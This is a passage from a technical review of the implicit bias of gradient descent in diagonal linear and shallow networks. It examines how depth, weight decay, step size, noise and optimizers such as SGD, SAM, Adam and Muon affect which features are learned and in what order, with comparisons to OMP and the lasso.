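| 2 | 528 | 410 |
| 3 | 19,178 | 3,096 |
| 4 | 1,485,677 | 8,062 |

Using the same initial weight at every depth exaggerates the effect, because that weight gives a much smaller initial coefficient in a deeper network. Even with the initial coefficient fixed, most of the effect comes from slower training. Suppose a true feature has coefficient 1 and noise gives a false one a correlation of 0.3. Under gradient flow from an initial coefficient of 0.00001, the period between the true feature reaching 0.9 and the false one reaching 0.1 is 7.5 times as long at depth 3 as at depth 2, and 20 times as long at depth 4. The measured ratios are 7.6 and 19.7. Relative to the length of training, the gain is much smaller. The period ends at 2.3 times its starting time at depth 2, 3.2 times at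 depth 3 and 3.3 times at depth 4, which is nearly the limit of 1/0.3. The stopping time can therefore be less precise in a deeper network, with most of this gain coming from the step from depth 2 to depth 3, but training takes many more iterations.

Matt and Stöger also ran experiments with noisy data and found $\rho$ very close to 1, so depth-2 networks approached the L1 solution slowly and deeper ones approached it faster. They suggest that deeper networks may therefore predict better, but this does not follow from closeness to the L1 solution alone, because that solution also fits the noise.

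### Weight decay

Weight decay adds a multiple of the sum of squared weights to the loss. Its effect on a coefficient follows from the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means. If $\beta = w_1 w_2 \cdots w_N$, then

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^N w_j^2 \;\ge\; \Big(\prod_{j=1}^N w_j^2\Big)^{1/N} = |\beta|^{2/N},$$

with equality when all the weights have the same size. The smallest sum of squares that produces $\beta$ is therefore $N|\beta|^{2/N}$. As *Deep Weight Factorization* (2025) explains, an optimum must have balanced weights, because otherwise rebalancing them would lower the penalty without changing the predictions.

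At depth 2 this penalty is $2|\beta|$, which matches the lasso penalty up to a constant. At greater depths the exponent is below 1, so the penalty favours one large coefficient over several smaller ones. In the three-feature example, the penalty at depth 2 is 4 for the solution (1, 1, 0) and 5 for (0, 0, 2.5). At depth 3 the values are 6 and 5.5, so weight decay now favours the sparser solution. Depth therefore changes the preferred solution here, unlike in regression without a penalty.

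Training may still not find it. The penalty $|\beta|^{2/N}$ has infinite slope at zero when $N$ is above 2, so adding a small amount of feature 3 always increases the total penalty. Therefore (1, 1, 0) remains a local minimum among the exact fits.

Small initial weights make this harder. With loss $\tfrac12\|y - X\beta\|^2 + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\sum w_j^2$ and equal positive weights, each weight changes at rate $w^{N-1}u - \lambda w$, so it grows only if

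$$w^{N-2}\, u > \lambda .$$

At depth 2, a feature starts to grow only if its correlation with the residual, $u$, exceeds the weight decay strength, $\lambda$. This is the lasso's entry condition, and it holds for any nonzero starting weight. At greater depths, the condition also depends on the starting weight. For a feature with residual correlation 1 and an initial coefficient of 0.0001 to grow, $\lambda$ must be below 0.046 at depth 3 and below 0.004 at depth 5. With stronger weight decay, the feature shrinks to zero even if it would fit the target perfectly.

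The same sharper penalty does not describe training without weight decay. Plain linear regression ends at the exact fit nearest to its starting weights. If a deep network did the same, then from vanishing weights it would find the fit with the smallest sum of squared weights, and so the smallest $\sum_i |\beta_i|^{2/N}$. Woodworth and colleagues showed that deep networks do not follow this nearest-fit rule. At depth 2, gradient descent and the rule share the L1 limit as the starting weights vanish, but they differ at any finite starting scale. At greater depths, even their limits differ.

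### Classification

When a linear model can separate two classes, the exponential and logistic losses approach zero only as the weights grow without bound. The starting weights become negligible, and the eventual classifier depends only on the direction in which the weights grow. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) showed that this direction is a stationary point of the problem of minimizing the sum of squared weights while keeping every example at least a fixed margin from the boundary. The result assumes that the loss goes to zero and that the weights and the gradients settle into fixed directions.

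For a diagonal network, the weight-decay calculation turns this problem into

$$\min_\beta \sum_i |\beta_i|^{2/N} \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_j \langle \beta, x_j\rangle \ge 1 \text{ for every example } j .$$

Gunasekar and colleagues proved that linear convolutional networks with full-width filters approach a stationary point of the corresponding problem for the frequency components of $\beta$. In a fully connected linear network with one output, the smallest sum of squared weights that produces $\beta$ is $N\|\beta\|_2^{2/N}$, which grows with the L2 norm. Such a network converges to the same L2 max-margin classifier at every depth. The bias towards sparsity comes from the diagonal arrangement of the weights, and depth strengthens it only in that arrangement.

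Above depth 2, a stationary point may not be the sparsest solution. The three-feature example shows this if its two dimensions are treated as two examples, both labelled +1. Using feature 3 alone then gives the smallest value of the depth-3 objective. But with equal starting weights, feature 3 accumulates correlation only 80% as fast as the other two, so a depth-3 network approaches the direction (1, 1, 0) instead of the sparser solution that uses only feature 3.

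Moroshko, Woodworth and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification*, asked how low the loss must be before these limits describe the classifier. For large initial weights $\alpha$, the network follows the L2 max-margin solution while $\log(1/\text{loss})$ is much smaller than $\alpha^N$. When the two are comparable, the network minimizes the same penalty between L2 and L1 that Woodworth and colleagues found for regression, and once $\log(1/\text{loss})$ is much larger, it reaches the L1 solution. The last two results require that the examples nearest the boundary stay the same. At depth 3 and above, a network can follow this path towards L1 before it turns towards an $L_{2/N}$ solution.

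In a depth-2 simulation with only three examples, getting close to the L1 limit from initial weights of 1 required a loss of about $10^{-434}$, far below the smallest positive number that double-precision arithmetic can represent (about $5 \times 10^{-324}$). From initial weights of 100, even leaving the L2 solution required a loss of about $10^{-8700}$, and getting close to the L1 limit required about $10^{-4{,}000{,}000}$. Moroshko and colleagues could follow training this far only because they divided each gradient by the loss.

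Smaller initial weights and greater depth both reduce the accuracy needed. In the three-feature example with an initial coefficient of 0.0001, feature 3's coefficient falls to 1% of the others' at a loss of about $10^{-436{,}000}$ at depth 2, but at a loss of about 0.5 at depth 3. Moroshko and colleagues also found faster convergence at depths 3 and 10, but they used data where the L1 and $L_{2/N}$ solutions coincide, so their comparison shows that deeper networks reach a sparse classifier sooner but doesn't test whether that classifier is sparser. The sparse classifiers that Gissin and colleagues obtained from deeper models are probably due more to the small initial weights than to the $L_{2/N}$ limit.

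The table gives the bias in each setting, for diagonal networks unless it names another kind.

| Setting | Depth | Resulting bias |
|---|---|---|
| Regression, vanishing equal weights | 1 | Smallest L2 norm |
| Regression, vanishing equal weights | 2 and above | Smallest L1 norm |
| Regression, vanishing unequal weights | 3 and above | Smallest weighted L1 norm |
| Regression, small initial coefficient $\varepsilon$ | 2 | Near the L1 solution, with error proportional to $\varepsilon^{1-\rho}$ |
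| Regression, small initial coefficient $\varepsilon$ | 3 and above | Near the L1 solution, with error proportional to $\varepsilon$ |
| Noisy regression with early stopping | 2 and above | Sparse estimate, with the same guaranteed error rate at every depth |
| Regression with weight decay | $N$ | Penalty $N\lvert\beta\rvert^{2/N}$ on each coefficient, with local minima above depth 2 |
| Classification, loss far from its limit | 2 and above | Between L2 and L1 for large initial weights, closer to L1 as the loss falls |
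| Classification, loss going to zero | 2 | L1 max-margin |
| Classification, loss going to zero | $N$ above 2 | Stationary point of the $L_{2/N}$ margin problem |
| Classification, fully connected linear network with one output | Any | L2 max-margin |

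## Step size, noise and the choice of optimizer

In practice, training uses finite steps, gradients estimated from a few examples, and often an optimizer other than plain gradient descent. In linear networks, small steps and minibatch noise mostly preserve the order in which gradient flow learns features. Large steps can change which solution training reaches, and some optimizers learn the features at about the same time or in reverse order.

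### How noise shrinks the starting weights

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes each step from a minibatch, a few training examples chosen at random. Pesme, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion (2021), in *Implicit Bias of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks*, showed that in a depth-2 network this has the same effect on the solution as starting from smaller weights. The mechanism is easiest to see in the two-sign form, $\beta_i = w_{+,i}^2 - w_{-,i}^2$, with both weights starting at $\alpha$. Let $c_i$ be the residual correlation of feature $i$ on the current minibatch, and let the step size $\eta$ absorb constant factors. One step gives

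$$w_{+,i} \leftarrow (1 + \eta c_i)\, w_{+,i}, \qquad w_{-,i} \leftarrow (1 - \eta c_i)\, w_{-,i} .$$

Each step therefore multiplies the product $w_{+,i} w_{-,i}$ by $1 - \eta^2 c_i^2$. Gradient flow keeps this product at $\alpha^2$, but moderate finite steps reduce it whether $c_i$ is positive or negative. Even noise that averages to zero shrinks the product, because raising a weight by 10% and then lowering it by 10% leaves 99% of it. After a thousand steps with $\eta c_i = \pm 0.1$, the product is about 0.00004 of its original value.

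The penalty $Q_\alpha$, which determines where gradient flow ends, depends on the starting weights only through this product. SGD therefore ends roughly where gradient flow would have ended from smaller weights, which is closer to the smallest L1 norm. Pesme and colleagues modelled SGD as a continuous random process and derived the effective starting weight

$$\alpha_{\infty,i} = \alpha \exp\!\Big(-2\eta\, h_i \int_0^\infty L\, dt\Big),$$

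where $h_i$ is the mean square of feature $i$ and $L$ is the training loss. The longer the loss stays high, the smaller the effective starting weight and the sparser the solution. The result holds with high probability for small enough steps.

Pesme and colleagues tested this on problems with 40 examples and 100 features, five of which were true features. SGD's solutions predicted better than those from full-batch gradient descent, which uses every example at each step. They then computed the effective starting weights $\alpha_\infty$ from an SGD run and ran full-batch descent from those weights. It reached nearly the same solution as SGD, as the theory predicts. Adding random noise to the labels during training shrinks the effective starting weights further, but too much noise slows training or stops it from converging.

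These results describe the endpoint, but the same update also shows what happens to the selection order. Taking logarithms gives, for small steps,

$$\log w_{+,i} \approx \log \alpha + S_i - \tfrac12 \sum \eta^2 c_i^2 ,$$

where $S_i$ now adds up the minibatch correlations. Noise makes $S_i$ fluctuate, and the last term raises the amount of accumulated correlation that the feature needs. As $\alpha$ shrinks, the threshold and the last term both grow like $\ln(1/\alpha)$, while the fluctuations grow only like its square root. Random fluctuations should therefore matter mainly when two features are nearly tied. But if the last term is larger for some features than for others, it can change the order however small the starting weights are.

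### Large steps and sparse recovery

Even, Pesme and colleagues (2023), in *(S)GD over Diagonal Linear Networks*, analysed the actual steps at depth 2 instead of a continuous approximation. They defined the gain of a feature as

$$G_i = -\sum \ln \left|1 - \eta^2 c_i^2\right| ,$$

which measures how much the product of its two weights has shrunk. With small starting weights, training approximately minimizes a weighted L1 norm in which feature $i$ has weight $\ln(1/\alpha) + G_i/2$. If every feature has the same gain, the result is closer to the ordinary L1 solution. If the gains differ, training penalizes the features with the largest gains most. For $\alpha = 0.1$, a gain of 4.6 doubles a feature's penalty.

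For random Gaussian data, the total gain grows in proportion to the step size divided by the batch size, so halving the batch has about the same effect as doubling the step. However, full-batch descent and SGD distribute the gain differently across features. At the start of training, the full-batch correlation of a feature is close to its true coefficient, so the gain falls almost entirely on the true features. In SGD, the correlation from one example is $\langle \beta^*, x\rangle x_i$, which is usually nonzero even for an irrelevant feature. For independent Gaussian features with variance 1, its mean square is $\|\beta^*\|_2^2 + 2(\beta_i^*)^2$. With three true coefficients of 1, this is 5 for a true feature and 3 for an irrelevant one, compared with about 1 and 0 for full-batch descent.

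Large steps therefore help SGD find the sparse solution but can prevent full-batch descent from finding it. In an experiment by Even and colleagues with 20 examples, 30 features and three true coefficients, the test error of SGD fell as the step size grew, while that of full-batch descent rose. The effect was strongest just below the step size at which training diverges, a regime known as the edge of stability. There, the true coefficients oscillated and drifted towards zero under full-batch descent, whereas under SGD the fluctuations spread over all coefficients.

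A calculation with one training example shows why large steps can rule out the usual solution. Write each coefficient as $\beta_i = a_i b_i$ and use the loss $\tfrac12(\sum_i x_i a_i b_i - y)^2$. At an exact fit, the curvature of the loss in its steepest direction is

$$\sum_i x_i^2 (a_i^2 + b_i^2) \;\ge\; 2\sum_i x_i^2 |\beta_i| .$$

Gradient descent can settle at a minimum only if the curvature there is at most $2/\eta$, so the solution must satisfy $\sum_i x_i^2 |\beta_i| \le 1/\eta$. For input (2, 1) and target 2, the left side is 4 for the L1 solution (1, 0) and 2 for (0, 2). With a step size of 0.3, the limit is 3.33, so training cannot settle at (1, 0), and any solution where it does settle must give feature 2 a coefficient of at least 0.67. Gradient flow from small weights would leave that coefficient near zero.

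In other settings, the same limit on curvature favours sparsity. *Implicit Bias of the Step Size in Linear Diagonal Neural Networks* (2022) proves that, for data not centred at zero, large steps can lead to a sparse solution from starting weights at which gradient flow would stay close to an L2 solution. Applying the calculation above to the average input $\bar x$ suggests why the centring matters. When the loss is averaged over the examples, the curvature is at least $\sum_i \bar x_i^2 (a_i^2 + b_i^2)$. If all features have a similar nonzero mean, a large step size limits the ordinary L1 norm and also rules out large leftover weights. If every mean is zero, the bound is zero and does not restrict the weights. Whether large full-batch steps help or hurt therefore depends on the data and the starting weights.

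### Noise in deeper networks

In a deeper diagonal network, the effect of finite steps depends on how large a weight already is. With constants absorbed into $\eta$, one step multiplies a positive weight by $1 + \eta c_i w_i^{N-2}$, and expanding this for small steps gives

$$w_i^{-(N-2)} \leftarrow w_i^{-(N-2)} - (N-2)\,\eta c_i + \tfrac12 (N-1)(N-2)\,\eta^2 c_i^2\, w_i^{N-2} .$$

The middle term is the accumulated-correlation rule for gradient flow. The last term opposes it but is negligible while the weight is tiny. At depth 3 and above, finite steps therefore have little effect on unused features and mostly penalize features already in use. At these depths, SGD has less of the uniform shrinking that helped it at depth 2.

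Bartolomaeus and Rauhut reached a similar conclusion from their theory for any depth. The effective starting weights change mainly for features whose coefficients have moved a lot, including under SGD. They note that this does not directly promote sparsity, because it penalizes the nonzero coefficients. They also prove that the change grows at most linearly with the step size. With small enough steps, gradient descent and gradient flow still approximately recover the same sparse solution if the data satisfy a strong enough version of the null space property. In their experiments with 100 features, 20 examples and three true coefficients, the change grew about linearly with the step size, and gradient descent recovered the true features with a step size of 0.005.

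For full matrices, the closest result on selection order is *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, by Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026). They modelled SGD as gradient flow plus random noise whose size depends on the current weights. For a singular value $\sigma$ with target $s$, and without label noise, the variance of the noise is proportional to

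$$\frac{\eta}{b}\,(s-\sigma)^2\, \sigma^{\,4-4/N} ,$$

where $b$ is the batch size. The noise is negligible while the singular value is tiny and vanishes again once the network has learned it. It peaks when $\sigma$ reaches half its target at depth 2, or 60% at depth 4. It therefore has little chance to bring in a direction long before its turn or to disturb one that the network has already learned.

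In simulations by Corlouer and colleagues, a depth-6 network learned five singular values from largest to smallest under both full-batch gradient descent and SGD, but SGD took longer. They conclude that noise does not fundamentally alter the stepwise dynamics. Their theory assumes whitened inputs, balanced layers and weights aligned with the target's singular vectors, though the experiments gave similar results when the weights were not exactly balanced or aligned. This is good evidence that learning remains stepwise under noise, but because the inputs are whitened, it does not show whether a noisy network selects features by current or accumulated correlation.

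### Momentum

Momentum adds a fraction of the previous update to each new one. Pesme and colleagues note that it does not change the solution that ordinary linear regression reaches. In a depth-2 diagonal network, it can make the learning phases overlap more. Suppose two small weights have constant residual correlations of 1 and 0.5, and the step size is 0.01. Without momentum, the first weight grows by 1% per step and the second by 0.5%. If each update includes 90% of the previous one, they eventually grow by 6.5% and 3.8% per step, so the first weight's growth rate is about 1.7 times the second's instead of twice.

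Both weights grow faster with momentum, but the ratio of their exponential growth rates falls from about 2 to 1.7. If both coefficients start at 0.0001, the second is about 0.02 when the first reaches 1, compared with 0.01 without momentum. The feature with the larger correlation is still learned first. With a step size of 0.001, the ratio is 1.92, so momentum has little effect on the order when steps are small.

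### Sharpness-aware minimization

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), a method for finding weights whose neighbours also have low loss, can reverse the greedy order. Each step first moves the weights a fixed distance $\rho$ in the direction that raises the loss fastest and computes the gradient there. It then returns to the original weights and takes a descent step with that gradient. Moon, Si and Yun (2026), in *Minor First, Major Last*, found that a depth-2 diagonal network trained with SAM can rely on weaker features first and stronger ones later.

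Their simplest dataset is one example with input (1, 2) and label +1. Feature 2 is the major feature because a unit of its coefficient moves the prediction twice as far. Gradient flow from equal weights always favours it. Under SAM, with small steps and equal weights in both layers, the coefficient of a feature with input $\mu_j$ grows at the relative rate

$$r_j = 2\mu_j \left(1 - \frac{\rho\,\mu_j}{n}\right), \qquad n = \sqrt{2 \textstyle\sum_i \mu_i^2 w_i^2} .$$

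Time here runs faster as the loss falls, which changes the speed of training but not its path. The fraction in brackets is the share of the weight that the uphill move removes, and it is twice as large for feature 2. SAM always rescales the gradient to length $\rho$, so the uphill move is large relative to small weights. If $n$ is below $2\rho$, the uphill move reverses the sign of feature 2's weight, and the descent step then shrinks the original weight.

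For $\rho = 1$ and all weights starting at 0.6, the growth equations give the following path.

| Rescaled time | Coefficient of feature 1 | Coefficient of feature 2 | Faster growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.36 | 0.36 | Feature 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.78 | 0.33 | Feature 1 |
| 1.7 | 2.2 | 0.57 | Equal |
| 3.2 | about 25 | about 25 | Feature 2 |

Feature 2 shrinks at first and starts to recover once $n$ passes 2. It grows faster than feature 1 after $n$ passes 3, but takes much longer to catch up. This depends on the starting weights. If they are 0.5, both coefficients shrink to zero and the network never learns the example. If they are above about 0.95, feature 2 grows faster throughout.

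This effect requires the normalization. If SAM moved uphill by $\rho$ times the unnormalized gradient, the move would shrink along with the weights, and for any $\rho$ below 1/3, feature 2 would grow faster at every starting scale.

Moon and colleagues proved that if the loss goes to zero and the direction of the coefficients converges, SAM ends at the same L1 max-margin solution as gradient descent. But in the example, the two coefficients become equal only when the loss is about $10^{-33}$, so in practice training would stop while the model still relied mainly on the weaker feature. With smaller $\rho$, the reversal can end much earlier. The path depends only on the ratio of the weights to $\rho$, so with $\rho = 0.05$ and starting weights of 0.03, the coefficients become equal at about 0.06, while the loss is still about 0.6.

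At depth 1, SAM ends at the same L2 max-margin solution as gradient descent, so the reversal requires a product of weights. Moon and colleagues saw similar behaviour in experiments with several examples, ordinary finite steps and deeper diagonal networks. They also studied a version of SAM that moves every weight uphill by the same amount, $\rho$. At depth 2 on the one-example dataset, a coefficient can then grow only if its weights start above $\rho$. If only the weaker feature's weights start above $\rho$, the network relies on that feature permanently.

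### Sign descent, Adam and Muon

Sign descent moves every weight by the same amount, using only the sign of its gradient to choose the direction. Adam, a widely used optimizer, divides a running average of each weight's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. Without the averaging and the small constant in the denominator, Adam reduces to sign descent.

In a diagonal network with shared positive weights, sign descent raises the weight of every feature with positive residual correlation at the same speed, so a feature with correlation 0.01 grows as fast as one with correlation 1. If all weights start equal, their coefficients pass any small threshold together, at every depth. In the example with input (2, 1) and target 2, both coefficients rise together until training ends near (0.67, 0.67), the exact fit with the smallest maximum coefficient. Gradient flow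 from small weights would approach (1, 0).

Sign descent learns features in the opposite order to gradient descent if we count a feature as learned when it reaches a given fraction of its target. For the uncorrelated targets 12, 6, 4 and 3 used by Gissin and colleagues, a depth-2 coefficient under sign descent is the square of a steadily growing weight, so smaller targets take less time to reach. The table shows when each coefficient reaches half its target, with time in different units for the two methods.

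| Target | Gradient flow | Sign descent |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.97 | 2.44 |
| 6 | 1.83 | 1.72 |
| 4 | 2.65 | 1.40 |
| 3 | 3.44 | 1.21 |

Muon, an optimizer for weight matrices, applies a similar idea to singular values. It keeps the singular vectors of the update matrix but sets its singular values to approximately 1. In a two-layer linear network with whitened inputs and equal small initial weights aligned with the target's singular vectors, Muon without momentum raises all the singular values of the product of the two weight matrices together, so those with smaller targets reach them first. Greedy learning of rank depends on the strongest direction growing fastest, so it does not occur here.

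These calculations leave out the running averages in Adam and Muon, and the Muon example also assumes aligned weights, so they predict how the full optimizers might behave but do not establish it. An easy test would be to train the same diagonal network with gradient descent and with Adam and compare when each feature emerges.

Gradient flow selects features in an order that depends on each weight moving at a speed proportional to its own gradient. Small finite steps approximately preserve this proportionality, and SGD preserves it on average. Sign descent removes it, and SAM uses the gradient from a different point. The link between accumulated correlation and selection order therefore applies to gradient descent and its close variants but not to every optimizer, and the same limit applies to the comparison with OMP and the lasso.

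## Two-layer nonlinear networks: features are formed as well as chosen

A diagonal network has its own weights for each entry on a fixed list of features, so training can only decide which entries to use and when. A two-layer nonlinear network has no such list. It computes

$$f(x) = \sum_i a_i\, \sigma(w_i^\top x),$$

where neuron $i$ has input weights $w_i$ and an output weight $a_i$, and $\sigma$ is a fixed nonlinear function called the activation. The neuron's feature is the function $\sigma(w_i^\top x)$, which changes whenever training turns $w_i$. OMP could imitate this only with a separate atom for every possible direction. Part of greedy selection survives, because small neurons turn towards whatever the network has not yet fitted and one of them grows first. But the network can also reshape a feature that it already uses, and this can change the order in which it learns the parts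 of a target.

### How a small neuron finds its direction

The theory of Kunin and colleagues, Alternating Gradient Flows (AGF), covers nonlinear neurons as well as linear ones, provided that $\sigma(0) = 0$. Write $\theta = (w, a)$ for a neuron's weights and $r(x)$ for the residual. The neuron's utility is the correlation of its output with the residual:

$$U(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\, a\,\sigma(w^\top x)\, r(x)\,\big].$$

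Tiny neurons barely affect the predictions, so the residual stays almost constant and each neuron moves independently to increase its own utility. Let $\kappa$ be the lowest power of the neuron's size that appears in the utility. If $\sigma$ has a nonzero slope at zero and the residual has some linear correlation with the inputs, $\kappa$ is 2, because the utility begins with products of $a$ and $w$. The direction $\bar\theta = \theta/\|\theta\|$ and the size $\|\theta\|$ then follow

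$$\frac{d\bar\theta}{dt} = \|\theta\|^{\kappa-2}\, P\,\nabla U(\bar\theta), \qquad \frac{d\|\theta\|}{dt} = \kappa\,\|\theta\|^{\kappa-1}\, U(\bar\theta),$$

where $P$ removes the part of the gradient that would change only the size. A neuron that starts at size 0.001 must grow a thousandfold before it matters to the predictions, but its direction only has to turn through some fixed angle. Most of the turning therefore happens while the loss is still flat. Researchers call this early alignment.

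A neuron becomes active when its size reaches about 1. This happens when its accumulated utility, the integral of $\kappa U(\bar\theta)$ over time, reaches the threshold for a diagonal network with $\kappa$ in place of the depth, which is $\ln(1/\|\theta(0)\|)$ if $\kappa = 2$ and $(\|\theta(0)\|^{-(\kappa-2)} - 1)/(\kappa-2)$ if $\kappa > 2$. Unlike depth, $\kappa$ can differ between parts of the same target.

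### Alternating Gradient Flows

AGF turns this description into an algorithm.

1. Start with every neuron dormant, meaning tiny.
2. Let each dormant neuron turn to increase its utility, and add up that utility until one neuron reaches its threshold.
3. Move that neuron to the active set. The other dormant neurons keep the directions and sizes they have reached.
4. Train the active neurons together until the loss stops falling. A neuron that shrinks back towards zero becomes dormant again.
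5. Compute the new residual and return to step 2, unless no dormant neurons remain or training has reached a local minimum.

As in Greedy Low-Rank Learning, step 2 resembles OMP's selection and step 4 is a less constrained version of OMP's refit. Because of step 3, a neuron's activation time still depends on earlier phases.

Kunin and colleagues proved that, for diagonal networks, AGF reduces to the accumulated-correlation algorithm of Pesme and Flammarion as the initialization shrinks to zero. AGF also recovers the greedy learning of rank in fully connected linear networks. For attention-only linear transformers that learn regression from examples in their input, it recovers the known result that each new attention head captures the largest principal component of the inputs that no active head has captured.

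The main nonlinear result concerns modular addition, in which the network receives two numbers $a$ and $b$ between 0 and $p-1$ and must output $a + b$ modulo $p$. Kunin and colleagues encoded each number by cyclically shifting a fixed vector by that many places, and they used the activation $\sigma(z) = z^2$. Any such vector is a sum of waves of different frequencies. They proved that a neuron's initial utility is highest when all its weight vectors are cosine waves at the frequency with the largest amplitude in the encoding. The utility has no other local maxima, so neurons form waves at that frequency from almost every starting direction, without being given a list of waves to choose from.

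After the network learns the strongest frequency, the utility keeps the same form with that frequency removed, so the network learns frequencies in decreasing order of amplitude. With $p = 20$, 18 neurons and amplitudes of 10, 5 and 2.5, training followed this order, and a numerical run of AGF closely matched the training. The maximum utility is proportional to the cube of the amplitude, so here neurons aligned with the first frequency have eight times the utility of those aligned with the second. The proof simplifies AGF by activating a group of neurons together, and six neurons are enough to fit one frequency.

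This is good evidence that gradient descent can form useful features, but it doesn't show which selection rule the network follows. The frequencies don't interact, so OMP and the lasso would also select them in order of amplitude, given the waves as a dictionary. With the usual one-hot encoding (a vector with a single 1), all nonzero frequencies have the same amplitude, so the theory predicts no order and the starting weights must determine it.

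Kunin and colleagues' proof that AGF matches gradient flow in the limit covers only diagonal networks, and they note that practical loss curves often have no visible steps. For networks with the ReLU activation, which sets negative values to zero, Boursier, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion (2022) proved global convergence when the inputs are orthogonal. Turnbull, Ottlik and Simon (2026) write in *A "feature ODE" describing the learning behavior of shallow MLPs* that those results also show a staircase decomposition of the loss.

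### Quadratic networks need a bias term

One-at-a-time learning can fail even in a simple nonlinear network. Gissin and colleagues studied a network that squares each neuron's input and adds up the results:

$$f(x) = \sum_i (w_i^\top x)^2 = x^\top W^\top W x .$$

This is a depth-2 matrix factorization whose measurements are the matrices $xx^\top$. Let $s_i$ be the singular values of $W^\top W$ and $s_i^*$ their targets. For Gaussian inputs and starting weights that favour no direction, one might expect the depth-2 coefficient equation, $ds_i/dt = s_i(s_i^* - s_i)$. Squared error instead gives

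$$\frac{ds_i}{dt} = s_i\Big[(s_i^* - s_i) + \tfrac12 \sum_j (s_j^* - s_j)\Big].$$

The sum gives every direction the same extra push, including those the target does not use. It appears because the square of any input has a positive average, so all the features share a constant part. For two perpendicular directions, the cosine between their squared features is 1/3. In sparse regression terms, every feature in the dictionary overlaps with every other.

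The table shows the effect for targets of 12, 6, 4 and 3, plus one unused direction, all starting at 0.0001. The values were calculated as if the growth rates stayed constant until the largest value reached 1.

| Target | Growth rate without the sum | Growth rate with it | Value reached without the sum | Value reached with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | 24.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 6 | 18.5 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
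| 4 | 4 | 16.5 | 0.002 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 3 | 15.5 | 0.001 | 0.03 |
| 0 | 0 | 12.5 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |

The first value also overshoots. If it could settle before the others grew, it would reach 16.3 instead of 12, because its feature would have to supply part of the constant that the other features would otherwise supply.

Gissin and colleagues corrected this by adding a trainable constant $b$, called a bias, to the output. With $b^*$ as its target, the equations become

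$$\frac{ds_i}{dt} = s_i\Big[(s_i^* - s_i) + \tfrac12 \sum_j (s_j^* - s_j) + \tfrac12 (b^* - b)\Big],$$

$$\frac{db}{dt} \propto \sum_j (s_j^* - s_j) + (b^* - b).$$

When the bias has fully adjusted to the current singular values, the right side of its equation is zero. The last two terms in the first equation then cancel, which leaves the uncoupled equation. The bias adjusts quickly because its rate of change has no factor of $s_i$, which would slow it down while the singular values are tiny.

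In experiments with a rank-4 target, the singular values of the network without a bias rose together and overshot. With few training examples, that network also ended at a higher rank. With a bias that started at its best initial value, the singular values rose one at a time and the network found the low-rank solution.

With the coupling, the strongest direction still grows fastest, but the phases are much harder to separate. For the second value to be only 0.01 when the first reaches 1, the initial value would have to be about $7 \times 10^{-9}$ instead of 0.0001. Whether a network appears to learn greedily at ordinary scales can therefore depend on a single extra parameter.

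### A target that OMP and the network learn in opposite orders

Suppose that each input coordinate is 1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of the others, and that the target is

$$y = 0.5\,x_1 + x_1 x_2 .$$

Different products of coordinates are then uncorrelated. If the dictionary contains every product, the target's correlation is 0.5 with $x_1$, 1 with $x_1x_2$ and 0 with everything else. OMP selects $x_1x_2$ first, which cuts the mean squared error from 1.25 to 0.25. The lasso and a diagonal network with equal starting weights for every product also select $x_1x_2$ first. The difference between current and accumulated correlation does not matter here.

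A two-layer network normally learns $x_1$ first. To see why, take an activation that is approximately $z + z^2/2$ near zero. The utility of a small neuron at the start of training is

$$U = 0.5\, a w_1 + a w_1 w_2 .$$

The first term is a product of two small weights, and the second is a product of three. For a neuron of size 0.01, the first term is at most 0.000025 and the second is at most about 0.0000002. The neuron therefore turns towards $x_1$, although $x_1x_2$ has twice the correlation with the target.

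The activation thresholds imply that, if each term were a separate target and the neuron had already found its best direction, the neuron would activate after about 9 units of time for $0.5x_1$ and 171 for $x_1x_2$. The term $x_1x_2$ would need a coefficient of about 19 to activate a neuron as early as $0.5x_1$ does. A term's correlation determines how fast the neuron grows, and its degree, the number of coordinates multiplied together, determines how much the neuron must grow before it activates.

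High dimension has a similar effect even when neurons are not small overall. If a neuron's input weight vector has length 1 and is spread over $d$ coordinates, each weight is about $1/\sqrt{d}$ in size. The gradient of the utility is $a(0.5 + w_2)$ for $w_1$ and $a w_1$ for $w_2$. With $d = 10{,}000$, the first gradient is about 0.5 times the output weight and the second only about 0.01 times. Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering*, give a more general version of this argument, in which a random direction in $m$ dimensions has a squared overlap of only about $m^{-k}$ with a fixed component of degree $k$.

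Once a neuron has learned $x_1$, the product becomes much easier to learn. If $a$ and $w_1$ have both grown to 0.7, the remaining target, $x_1x_2$, pushes $w_2$ at a speed of about $a w_1 = 0.5$, compared with about 0.00005 when the neuron had size 0.01. The neuron therefore turns partly towards $x_2$ and begins to compute the product. OMP would add $x_1x_2$ as a separate atom, but the network can build it by changing a neuron it already uses.

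The order also depends on the size of the linear coefficient and on the activation. In high dimension, with the output weights and activation constants set to 1, the push from $c\,x_1$ is larger than the push from $x_1x_2$ only if $c$ is above about $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is 0.1 for $d = 100$. With the activation $z^2$, the network cannot represent $x_1$. With tanh and no biases, it cannot represent $x_1x_2$, because every function it computes changes sign when all the inputs do.

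### Staircases

The example is the simplest case of a staircase, a target whose terms introduce new coordinates a few at a time. In *The merged-staircase property*, Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022) asked which targets a two-layer network can learn from a number of examples proportional to the input dimension $d$. The inputs were random signs, and the target depended on only a few of their coordinates. As $d$ grows, the starting weights on those coordinates shrink to zero.

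A target has the merged-staircase property if its terms can be put in an order where each adds at most one new coordinate. For example, $x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3$ has the property, but $x_1 + x_1x_2x_3$ does not. In the second target, the weight on $x_2$ gets a nonzero gradient only if the weight on $x_3$ is nonzero, and vice versa. In the limit both weights start at zero, so they stay at zero.

For the target $0.5x_1 + x_1x_2$, the limiting equations show the order directly. With the same activation as before and fixed output weights, the weights begin to grow as

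$$w_1 \approx 0.5\,a\,t, \qquad w_2 \approx 0.25\,a^2 t^2 .$$

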